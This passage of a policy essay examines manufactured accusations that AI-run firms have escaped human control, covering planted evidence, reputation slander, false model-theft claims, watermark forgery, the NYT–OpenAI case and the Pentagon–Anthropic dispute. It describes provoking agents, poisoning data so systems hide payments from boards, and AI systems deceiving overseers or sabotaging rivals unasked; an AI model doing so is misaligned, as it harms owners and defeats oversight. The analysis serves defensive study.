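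The FDA has had a milder version of this problem with petitions that people wrote. The law sets a deadline for answering petitions against generic drugs, and the agency has moved staff away from other work to meet it, including answering other citizen petitions. It told Congress that the rule puts these petitions ahead of others that may raise important public health concerns. The FDA kept raising the problem even though it received only a handful of these petitions a year.

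An intake office can't solve this by rejecting every complaint that AI helped to write. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, which led the maintainers to make about 50 fixes. A small supplier that Larkmoor's systems had really cheated might likewise need AI to find the pattern in thousands of invoices. Asking for something checkable, such as an account number or a dated invoice, would help here too. The office could also group complaints that rest on the same evidence. Pellgate's 300 complaints might then become one question about the second account, and Larkmoor's board could answer it with its minutes.

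## Planted and forged evidence against AI systems

When an overseer asks accusers for checkable evidence, such as a dated invoice, a dishonest accuser has a reason to forge it. Planted evidence is evidence that the accuser creates, or causes the target to produce, to trigger a warning indicator. Pellgate could plant evidence against Larkmoor in three ways.

Pellgate could forge a record, such as a statement from a bank account that does not exist. It could also provoke Larkmoor's systems by posing as a supplier and offering the purchasing agent a rebate for leaving an invoice out of the quarterly summary. If the agent refused thousands of times and agreed once, Pellgate could publish only that reply. Or Pellgate could cause lasting misbehaviour by corrupting data the systems rely on until they really do hide payments, and then report that they do.

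A call to the bank would expose the forged statement. The provoked reply is genuine, but it may reveal little about how the agent behaves unprovoked. The report of misbehaviour that the accuser caused is the hardest for an overseer to handle, because it is true.

### Fake praise on Amazon

Sellers on Amazon's marketplace have framed one another for breaking the company's rules. When Amazon cracked down on sellers who bought fake five-star reviews, some sellers bought them for their competitors, hoping that Amazon would suspend them. Longreads, which carries an excerpt from an investigation by The Verge, mentions a seller named Plansky as a victim of one such "five-star bomb". After hoverboards started exploding in 2016 and Amazon grew stricter about safety, sellers bought each other's products, set fire to them and posted photographs of them in reviews.

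A burst of fake positive reviews shows that somebody bought them, but not who. Once Amazon began suspending sellers over such bursts, they became weaker evidence that the seller had cheated, because a competitor could buy them to get the seller suspended. Calls to the regulator's hotline became weaker evidence in the same way once competitors could profit from them. Overseers of AI-run firms can expect the same of any indicator that an outsider can trigger. For example, Pellgate can pay money into Larkmoor's account from a company with an alarming name, though it can't easily change Larkmoor's profit margin.

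In *Fraudulent Tactics on Amazon Marketplace*, Schneier quotes the same investigation on a seller named Harris, whom someone had targeted for almost a year. Harris had trademarked his survival watch but not the name of his Amazon account. The hijacker trademarked that name and submitted as proof a photograph from Harris's listings that showed Harris's hands. Amazon's brand-protection program then gave the hijacker the power to remove Harris from his own product pages. An official who checked only whether the trademark was registered would have sided with the hijacker.

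Bribing insiders can make planted evidence unnecessary or more effective. In 2020 federal prosecutors in Seattle charged six people with paying more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), the insiders suspended competitors' accounts and passed on details of Amazon's algorithms, which helped the group flood competitors' listings with fake negative reviews. One of the six, a former Amazon employee, later pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received 10 months in prison and a $50,000 fine, according to the IRS.

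The bribes show that inside knowledge of a fraud check is worth money to people who want to trigger it against somebody else. So if overseers of AI-run organizations publish exactly which signs lead to a suspension, they tell accusers what to plant, but if they keep the signs secret, an innocent firm can't tell what it has to explain. The Amazon cases are individual stories and don't show how often sellers succeed in framing each other. They do apply well to AI-run firms in one respect, because the framers mostly had to fool the marketplace, and who ran the target mattered little.

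### False reports in reputation systems

A reputation system turns reports about past dealings into a score that strangers can use to decide whom to trust. AI-run firms may come to choose suppliers by such scores, because software can compare thousands of them before each purchase. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) uses the term "slandering" for filing false complaints about others. One slanderer usually has little effect, so attackers tend to work in groups or operate many identities. But where large sums are at stake, even a few false complaints can seriously harm a business.

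The designer must decide how sensitive the score should be to complaints. Suppose a freight exchange suspends a haulier after five complaints from different customers, and a drifted haulier would attract ten genuine complaints a month. The exchange would stop the drifted haulier in about two weeks, but Pellgate could get Larkmoor suspended with five false identities. If the exchange waits for 50 complaints, Pellgate needs 50 identities, but the drifted haulier keeps operating for five months. A system that counted only praise would be immune to slander, but it would give honest customers no way to warn others.

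Hoffman and colleagues describe several defences. A system can verify who sent each report, limit how many identities one person can hold, and accept reports only from people who have done business with the target. The last defence makes an attack more expensive but does not stop a determined attacker. The Amazon sellers who burned their competitors' products had bought them first, and Pellgate could book 30 small shipments with Larkmoor through front companies and complain about every one. A firm could instead rely entirely on its own experience, but a supermarket hiring a new haulier has no experience with that haulier.

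Hoffman and colleagues warn that if slanderers behave well in all their other dealings, their attack may be hard to distinguish from deserved criticism. Many systems give more weight to reports from participants with good scores, so a cheat can also protect itself by slandering the people who reported it, which makes their reports count for less. A drifted firm could do this to its honest critics before they have persuaded anyone.

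The survey mainly covers file-sharing networks and similar systems from before 2009, where one person often held many identities. AI agents probably make this problem worse, because one operator can run thousands of them, and each can build a real history of small, honest transactions before it files a false report. To limit identities, an exchange would have to count the people or companies behind the agents rather than the agents.

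### Making an independent model look stolen

AI developers sometimes suspect that a competitor has copied one of their models. Researchers have proposed technical tests to settle such disputes, and *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a dishonest accuser could rig them.

In a typical test, the accuser gives a judge pictures that its own model mislabels in odd ways, such as calling a cat a truck. The judge shows the same pictures to the suspect's model. An independently trained model should rarely make the same mistakes, so if the suspect's model makes many of them, the judge concludes that it is a copy.

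Independently trained models share some mistakes. A slight change to a picture can make a model misclassify it, and other models often misclassify the altered picture too. A fair test of whether one model was copied from another therefore uses pictures that only a copy would misclassify in the same way. A dishonest accuser can instead choose pictures that almost any model would misclassify, making innocent competitors appear to have stolen the model.

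Liu and colleagues required the accuser to register its pictures before the suspect's model existed, so it could not tailor them to that model. They attacked six published schemes, using 100 pictures each time. They targeted models trained on two standard image collections, as well as Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service.

The results depend on how many shared mistakes the judge demands. Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible cut-off to be the average score of independent models and real copies, and with it the false claims succeeded against every scheme and every target. Five of the schemes count shared mistakes directly. Their cut-offs for Amazon's Rekognition ranged from 3% to 56%, and it shared about 68%. With the strictest cut-off, the score of the least similar real copy, one scheme resisted the attack on both image collections and another resisted it in one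 of the set-ups.

The attack also took little computing time. Training extra models took one and a half to three hours, and preparing the pictures then took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The accuser did not need a good model either. On one image collection, a model that was right 75% of the time was enough to accuse one that was right 86% of the time.

#### Testing the evidence on innocent models

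The best defence that Liu and colleagues propose is for the judge to train several models independently and run the accuser's pictures on them. If the test also labels these models as stolen, the judge knows that it is rigged. This measures how often innocent models fail the test, which is the part of the likelihood ratio that the accuser has an incentive to hide.

This check works only if the accuser registered its evidence early. Otherwise, the accuser can study the suspect's model first and find pictures that fool it but not the judge's own models. In 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a registered date. An accuser might also get access to the judge's models and design pictures that they answer correctly, so the judge should limit disputes or charge for them.

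The judge could instead write the test, so that the accuser doesn't choose the pictures. Some schemes need the judge only once a dispute arises, but others need the judge's help with every model before release, even though the great majority will never be disputed.

Developers can also train their models to resist altered pictures. In one experiment this cut the share of matching mistakes from 94.3% to 32.5%, which would still have exceeded one scheme's average-based cut-off of 29%. It also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

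Newer methods were also vulnerable to false claims at the start of 2025. *FIT-Print* (2025) tested such claims against three ways of identifying a model from its behaviour. After the attack, unrelated models looked about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more so. The paper proposes a replacement designed to resist them.

These experiments concern theft, and most of them used small image classifiers, so their success rates don't apply to accusations of drift, but the method of checking does. Suppose Pellgate reports that Larkmoor's systems failed 80 out of 100 tests of obedience to their owners. Before drawing any conclusion, a regulator should give the same tests to the systems of a haulier that nobody suspects. If those systems fail 78, the tests are hard, and Larkmoor's failures are little evidence of drift.

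### Text that carries another model's watermark

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's word choices. Readers don't notice it, but the developer can use a detector to recognize the model's writing. An accuser could write incriminating text that carries the pattern to make it look like the model's.

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) recounts two ways to make a language model appear to have written text it did not. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues worked out enough of a watermark's rules to forge it in new text. In 2024, Pang and colleagues changed a few words in text that a model had written, which could reverse its meaning or add hate speech while leaving the watermark detectable. Later defences tied the watermark to the meaning of the text. An early version made forgery harder but often missed small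 edits, and a 2025 version was better at detecting edits that changed the meaning.

The attacks have continued to improve. In *DITTO* (2025), the attacker trains a model to imitate the watermark of the model they want to frame, so a detector attributes the attacker's text to the framed model. Strengthening the forged signal usually makes the writing worse, which might expose the forgery, but *DITTO* found that the signal could be made much stronger without noticeably reducing quality.

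*DualGuard* (December 2025) is designed to defend against both rewording and forgery. It is meant to help a developer tell whether harmful content came from the model or from somebody who altered the text later. *RLSpoofer* (April 2026) tested six watermarking schemes with five attacker models and reported critical vulnerabilities, despite needing relatively few samples of watermarked text. *MarkSec* (September 2026) analyses forgery separately from watermark removal and notes that a forger usually has to steal part of the signal first. Attackers therefore still seem to be ahead, at least against the schemes researchers have tested.

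A detector's advertised error rate can be badly misleading when evidence may have been forged, because it assumes that nobody is trying to fool the detector. Suppose someone presents a threatening email to a supplier that carries the watermark of Larkmoor's systems, and the detector wrongly flags only one ordinary text in 100,000. If a drifted firm has a 10% chance of sending such an email, and a competitor has a 2% chance of forging one whether or not the firm has drifted, the email is only about six times as likely to appear if the firm has drifted as if it has not. If the probability of drift was 1% beforehand, the email raises it to less than 6%. A better detector would hardly change this result, because nearly all the doubt comes from the possibility of forgery.

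Larkmoor could answer by showing what its systems sent that day, if nobody can secretly alter its records. If Pellgate had changed a few words in a real email, comparing it with the original would reveal the edit. The watermark would still give an overseer a reason to ask for the records.

### OpenAI, The New York Times and provoked outputs

The best-known dispute over provoked evidence is the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. An exhibit in the complaint showed ChatGPT producing text that copied the newspaper's articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* recounts that in February 2024 the company accused the newspaper of manipulating its prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation" (repetition of training text) and called this a misuse of the product. The newspaper's lawyers replied that they had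 simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein held that the newspaper's many examples, together with widely publicized cases of copying by users, made it plausible that ChatGPT's users were infringing copyright, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). He dismissed some other claims. At that stage a judge decides only whether the complaint is plausible, so the ruling did not decide whether the prompts had been fair.

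#### How often ChatGPT copied

Both sides then looked for copying in ordinary use. OpenAI offered to search its own logs and hand over the conversations that involved the newspapers. The judges rejected the offer and ordered OpenAI to turn over all 20 million conversations in a sample, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. One purpose was to find out whether anyone had manipulated the evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*.

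OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the company's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%, and that the publishers' experts found slightly or much lower rates. It puts the longest copied passages at 29 and 43 words. OpenAI's page about the lawsuit says that the newspaper had first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. At the same rate, those would contain about 1,700 copies.

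Deliberate attempts produced more copying, but not much. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles and got back an average of 2.3% of their text. Experts for three of the publishers used over 250 million prompts, some on models the public cannot use. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works.

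The New York Times' *Motion for Sanctions* (2026), filed in July, disputes the sample of 20 million conversations and asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it, because OpenAI allegedly disobeyed court orders and failed to preserve its logs. It also asks for a finding that the full logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying. AP's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* quotes the filing's charge that OpenAI "chose obstruction".

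The date of the conversations also matters, because OpenAI at some point added a filter to block this kind of copying, and a low rate of copying afterward would not show that the rate had been low before. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million outputs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

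When *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) described the case on November 2, Judge Stein had not yet ruled on the requests for summary judgment, which could decide much of the case without a trial. The charge that the New York Times manufactured its evidence is therefore still unproven.

#### When a provoked output is fair evidence

If a model reproduces an article when provoked, that is good evidence that it has retained the article, because clever prompting can't make a model recite a long passage it never saw unless the prompt supplies the words. But it is poor evidence that ordinary readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the newspaper's exhibit bears mostly on what the model can do, and OpenAI's 24 copies bear on what it usually does.

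Drift has to last, so an accusation of drift is mainly about what a system usually does. A single provoked failure at Larkmoor would be much weaker evidence of drift than a single recited article is of retention. Suppose an innocent purchasing agent accepts a dishonest rebate once in 5,000 offers. If Pellgate sends 10,000 offers, it has an 86% chance of getting at least one acceptance to publish. The published reply would be genuine, but Pellgate could get a similar one from most innocent firms.

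Provocation can still be the only way to find some faults, since a system that hides money only when it detects no monitoring will look fine in ordinary records. An overseer should keep such evidence but ask for every prompt and reply, including those from attempts that failed to produce the fault. OpenAI made a similar request in March 2026, when it asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the newspaper's exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

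The accused should disclose its evidence on the same terms as the accuser. OpenAI's plan to search its own logs would have let the accused party decide what counted as a hit, just as the newspaper decided which replies went into its exhibit. If Pellgate hands over all 10,000 offers and Larkmoor hands over its full correspondence with real suppliers, an auditor can compare the agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior in its normal work.

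### Misbehaviour that the accuser caused

Data from outside an organization can make an AI model misbehave, whether the model learns from it during training or reads it while working. Suppose Pellgate uses such data to corrupt Larkmoor's AI systems, which then hide payments from Larkmoor's board for two months. Larkmoor would really have drifted from human direction, so Pellgate could announce the drift in a press release without making a single false statement.

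The accusation still meets all three tests for being manufactured, because Pellgate knowingly presents the result as Larkmoor's own drift to win the supermarket contract. It differs from the earlier examples of misleading statements because the missing fact does not clear the systems. A customer who learned the whole story would blame Pellgate but might still keep its money away from Larkmoor for a while.

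Pellgate deserves most of the blame, since nothing would have happened without it. Larkmoor may deserve some if it let its systems act on unverified data from strangers, just as a firm with human clerks would be at fault for paying any invoice that arrived in the post. A regulator should treat that as carelessness, not disloyalty. The board's failure to notice for two months is a separate fault, and it would be just as serious if the systems had gone wrong on their own.

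An overseer has to deal with the danger before it knows the cause, because the owners lose the same money whatever the cause is. But if the overseer suspends Larkmoor's contracts, Pellgate gets what it wanted. A narrower measure, such as requiring a director to approve every payment over $10,000, protects the owners and leaves the supermarket's deliveries running. Engineers could then look for the cause by restoring a copy of the systems from before the trouble started and running it with and without the suspect data. If the copy hides payments only when it receives that data, somebody should find out who sent the data.

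Larkmoor should have to produce the data before anyone accepts this defence. A firm whose systems had drifted on their own would also have reason to blame a saboteur, and the surveys on false claims of misinformation suggest that some people would believe it. How early the accuser knew is a useful clue. If Pellgate described the hidden payments before anyone outside Larkmoor could have seen them, it needs to explain how it knew about them.

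Security researchers also cause misbehaviour on purpose, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A researcher who tricks Larkmoor's payment system into moving a dollar, then tells the company exactly how she did it, has caused a real failure, but her report is an honest warning. She may still have broken the law if she had no permission. Pellgate could have sent the same report, but its accusation is manufactured because it left out its own part in causing the failure.

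If Pellgate is AI-run, its systems might have corrupted Larkmoor's data without any human asking them to. An investigator who traced the corruption to Pellgate would have to find out whether its managers knew. If they did not, and the systems had done this repeatedly, Pellgate would also have drifted from human direction.

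## When the accuser is a government: the Pentagon's finding against Anthropic

Pellgate needs a regulator, a judge or a customer to act on its accusation, but a government can act on its own. The same officials may make the accusation, assess the evidence and punish the accused, so the chance p that somebody acts is close to 1. The penalty F for a false accusation is also small for those officials, because taxpayers usually pay if the government loses in court.

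Suppose the army asks Larkmoor to carry ammunition through several towns and the board refuses. A minister then announces that Larkmoor's AI no longer obeys the board, and bars the company from public contracts. The minister may sincerely fear this, even if the decision is wrong. But if the minister wants to punish the board for refusing, the announcement is a pretext, meaning a stated reason for an official decision that is not the real one.

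An accusation used as a pretext can still be true. Larkmoor's systems might have drifted without the minister knowing it. Evidence of pretext helps explain why officials acted, but bears only indirectly on whether they were right. Officials who have no dispute with a company deserve more belief than a competitor does, because they can compel the company to produce records and may know things they cannot publish. Once they are in a dispute with it, their accusation deserves less belief for the same reason Pellgate's does.

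The closest documented case is the dispute between the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic is run by people, not AI, but a Pentagon official justified action against it by citing AI "drift", backdoors and possible sabotage. Two courts then examined the decision.

### From a contract dispute to two designations

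US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Throughout this period, the terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

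In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email from December to March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides also argued their case in public.

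On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, and said the decision was final.

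The paperwork came afterwards, with a four-page risk memorandum from Michael dated March 2 and Hegseth's formal determination on March 3. Hegseth relied on two laws, as the technology trade group CCIA explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives him a similar power, but only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges to its use. Anthropic therefore sued in California and Washington on March 9. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026), the company says it received a formal determination on March 19, ten days after suing.

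The announcement hurt Anthropic before any judge had reviewed the measures. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what it meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the FDA. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin suspended the measures on March 26.

The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. In April, its judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

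### The claims in Michael's memorandum

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, if the company felt someone had crossed its red lines. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned of AI "drift", in which new data from Anthropic could make Claude perform worse.

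Michael used the word to mean a decline in quality, whereas an overseer of Larkmoor would use it to mean a departure from the owners' orders. Anthropic answers to its directors and shareholders, so if Claude followed their instructions against the Pentagon's wishes, it would still be obeying its maker even as it failed its customer. Michael described the danger that the people running a supplier might turn their product against a buyer.

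Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two senior employees. They said that once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot read what users type, alter the model or switch it off. The company can only offer a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government submitted no evidence contradicting this. It had started an audit for malicious changes to Anthropic's software and did not claim to have found any. Its lawyers eventually wrote that access to the model after delivery was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

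The government then relied on the possibility that Anthropic would secretly corrupt a future version. This risk is harder to dismiss, because tests cover only a sample of situations and a skilled developer might hide a fault from them. But the government offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such a fault. The Pentagon also decides whether to install each new version, so it could protect itself by keeping the one it had.

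### Judge Lin's reasons for finding retaliation

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and misused Section 3252. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

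Under the legal test for retaliation, Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions without the criticism, not just that it could have.

Much of the evidence on the first step came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael's memorandum was calmer but perhaps more damaging. It was supposed to be the security analysis, yet he wrote in it that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

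Lin also inferred that Pentagon officials had written their justification to fit a conclusion they had already reached. Michael finished his analysis one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The only earlier document in the file was a contractor's background report, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, which gave no evidence of the alleged risks. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern during several years of dealings with Anthropic.

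Michael was also the wrong person to write the risk assessment. Pentagon regulations require it to come from the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael was the official negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganizations in 2025 because it had the expertise. But nobody had amended the regulations to reflect that change, and he did not claim that the intelligence office was unavailable.

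The government's account of the danger kept changing. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates, and by summer the government's lawyers were arguing about poisoned future models. A real danger of a mid-battle shutdown would have been the strongest reason for the designation, so when the government stopped citing it, Lin took this as a sign that it had never been the reason.

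Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that milder measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that none were available, but Lin found no discussion of any in the file. Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters that described no alternatives. The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude under ordinary purchasing rules, with Anthropic's help.

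Officials also dealt with Anthropic as if it were not dangerous. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply Claude, which would make little sense if he thought Claude was sabotaged. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model with strong hacking abilities.

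Finally, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Most suppliers of defence software could hide something in an update. The only remaining basis for the finding was the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin concluded came from the company's questions and public criticism.

#### The government's replies

The government had two good counterarguments. Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon acted only after he refused its contract term. It also kept negotiating after he criticized it in public, which would be strange if it wanted to punish criticism. Lin answered that Michael was negotiating by email while Hegseth prepared a public punishment, and that the Pentagon would probably have signed a deal quietly once it had made an example of Anthropic.

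The timing can't settle this, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused the contract term and criticized the government. Hegseth made "any lawful use" a requirement for AI contracts only in January 2026, so Lin's point that the restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone is weaker evidence than it seems. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. If the Pentagon was worried about restrictions on military use, it had no need to stop a caterer with an army contract from using Claude to plan menus, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order this.

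### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The Pentagon had concluded that it would pose a risk covered by the law if the Pentagon or its contractors kept building Claude into the Pentagon's systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

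The case depended mainly on the meaning of "supply chain risk". The 2018 law defines it as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors, so the law should apply only to those with bad intentions.

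The majority disagreed. As CCIA describes the opinion, Katsas read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow. Neither verb requires malice or secrecy, so a supplier can meet this definition by openly controlling what its product will do and declining to allow some of the uses its customer wants, even for admirable reasons. The majority wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

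On this reading, events that Lin thought minor become important. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice or even negligence. But malice is irrelevant under the majority's definition, and Claude's safeguards did get in the way of a government task. Michael also recalled a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to cross one of the red lines. Lin took this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander might reasonably see the call as a delay he could not risk in the middle of an operation.

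At the hearing in May, Katsas asked Anthropic's side to "forget about all the crazy rhetoric" and the supposed kill switch, saying the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that Anthropic might well add new red lines later.

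The majority also gave the Pentagon more deference than usual because the decision involved national security. This is understandable, because judges cannot test how an army would cope if a tool refused an order. Wrongly overruling the Pentagon could also get people killed, while wrongly siding with it costs a company money. But deference helps a dishonest official as much as a sincere one.

Anthropic had also argued that the designation was a pretext for punishing its speech. The majority rejected this as well, and held that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the 2018 law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes judges on this panel as writing in April that the impetus for the determination was Anthropic's refusal. If the Pentagon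 acted because of the refusal, it was responding to a business decision that affected its operations, and that is not retaliation for speech, even if the response was harsh.

Supporters of the ruling think this is how military purchasing should work. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, says the ruling's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government, argued after Lin's ruling that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", as AFPI quotes him. Both arguments are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but weaker reasons for officials to use a legal label that most people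 associate with spies and saboteurs.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. She concluded from the same list of verbs and the legislative history that the law was about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The list begins with words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggests that Congress wanted "otherwise manipulate" to cover other hostile acts of the same kind.

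Her strongest objection is to what the majority's definition implies. If enforcing a contractual restriction counts as manipulating the product, then a contractor that openly says it will enforce one is certain to do what the law forbids, rather than merely at risk of doing so. Almost any software supplier restricts how customers may use its product, and under this definition the Pentagon could designate one as soon as it considered those restrictions unreasonable.

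The majority's reading has an advantage because intent is hard to prove. A military that had to prove a supplier's bad intentions before removing its software might have to wait until after an attack. Henderson's reading would still let the Pentagon act on a risk, but only if it had some reason to suspect deception. CCIA, which sides with her, represents technology companies and joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so it has an interest in the outcome.

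### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts reached opposite results on decisions Hegseth made on the same day about the same company, but they applied different laws and reviewed slightly different actions.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply chain law |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation | The designation under the 2018 law |
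| Must the supplier pose a threat of hostile conduct? | Yes | No |
| Did the government violate the Constitution? | Yes | No |

Much of the disagreement about what a supply chain risk is comes from differences in the laws' wording. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a system. The 2018 law refers to "any person" and uses the weaker word "manipulate". A judge could therefore hold, without contradiction, that Anthropic was not an adversary but was a person who might manipulate a product.

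Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about motive partly because they were judging different actions. Lin was judging a government-wide ban and an order to every military contractor to cut ties with Anthropic, both of which officials had announced in angry posts, while the D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower formal decision. The judges may also have had different documents before them. Lin used Michael's friendly email of March 4 as evidence of bad faith. In June the D.C. Circuit combined Anthropic's case with a second petition, soon after the Pentagon had answered a request to reconsider.

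The two rulings still partly conflict. Both designations came out of the same negotiation within a few days, and it is hard to believe that Hegseth was retaliating when he used one law and sincere when he used the other. Lin thought the government's security claims contradicted its conduct, while the D.C. Circuit thought them reasonable enough to accept. They also disagreed about urgency. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to answer first, and cited the D.C. Circuit's August 18 decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. That decision required advance notice unless the government could show a particular need for speed. Five weeks later, the D.C. Circuit majority in Anthropic's case accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic immediately.

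Neither ruling cancels the other. Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the Section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic, so it may not need either law for much longer.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the secretary had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The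 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and nearby states. Both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Was the accusation manufactured?

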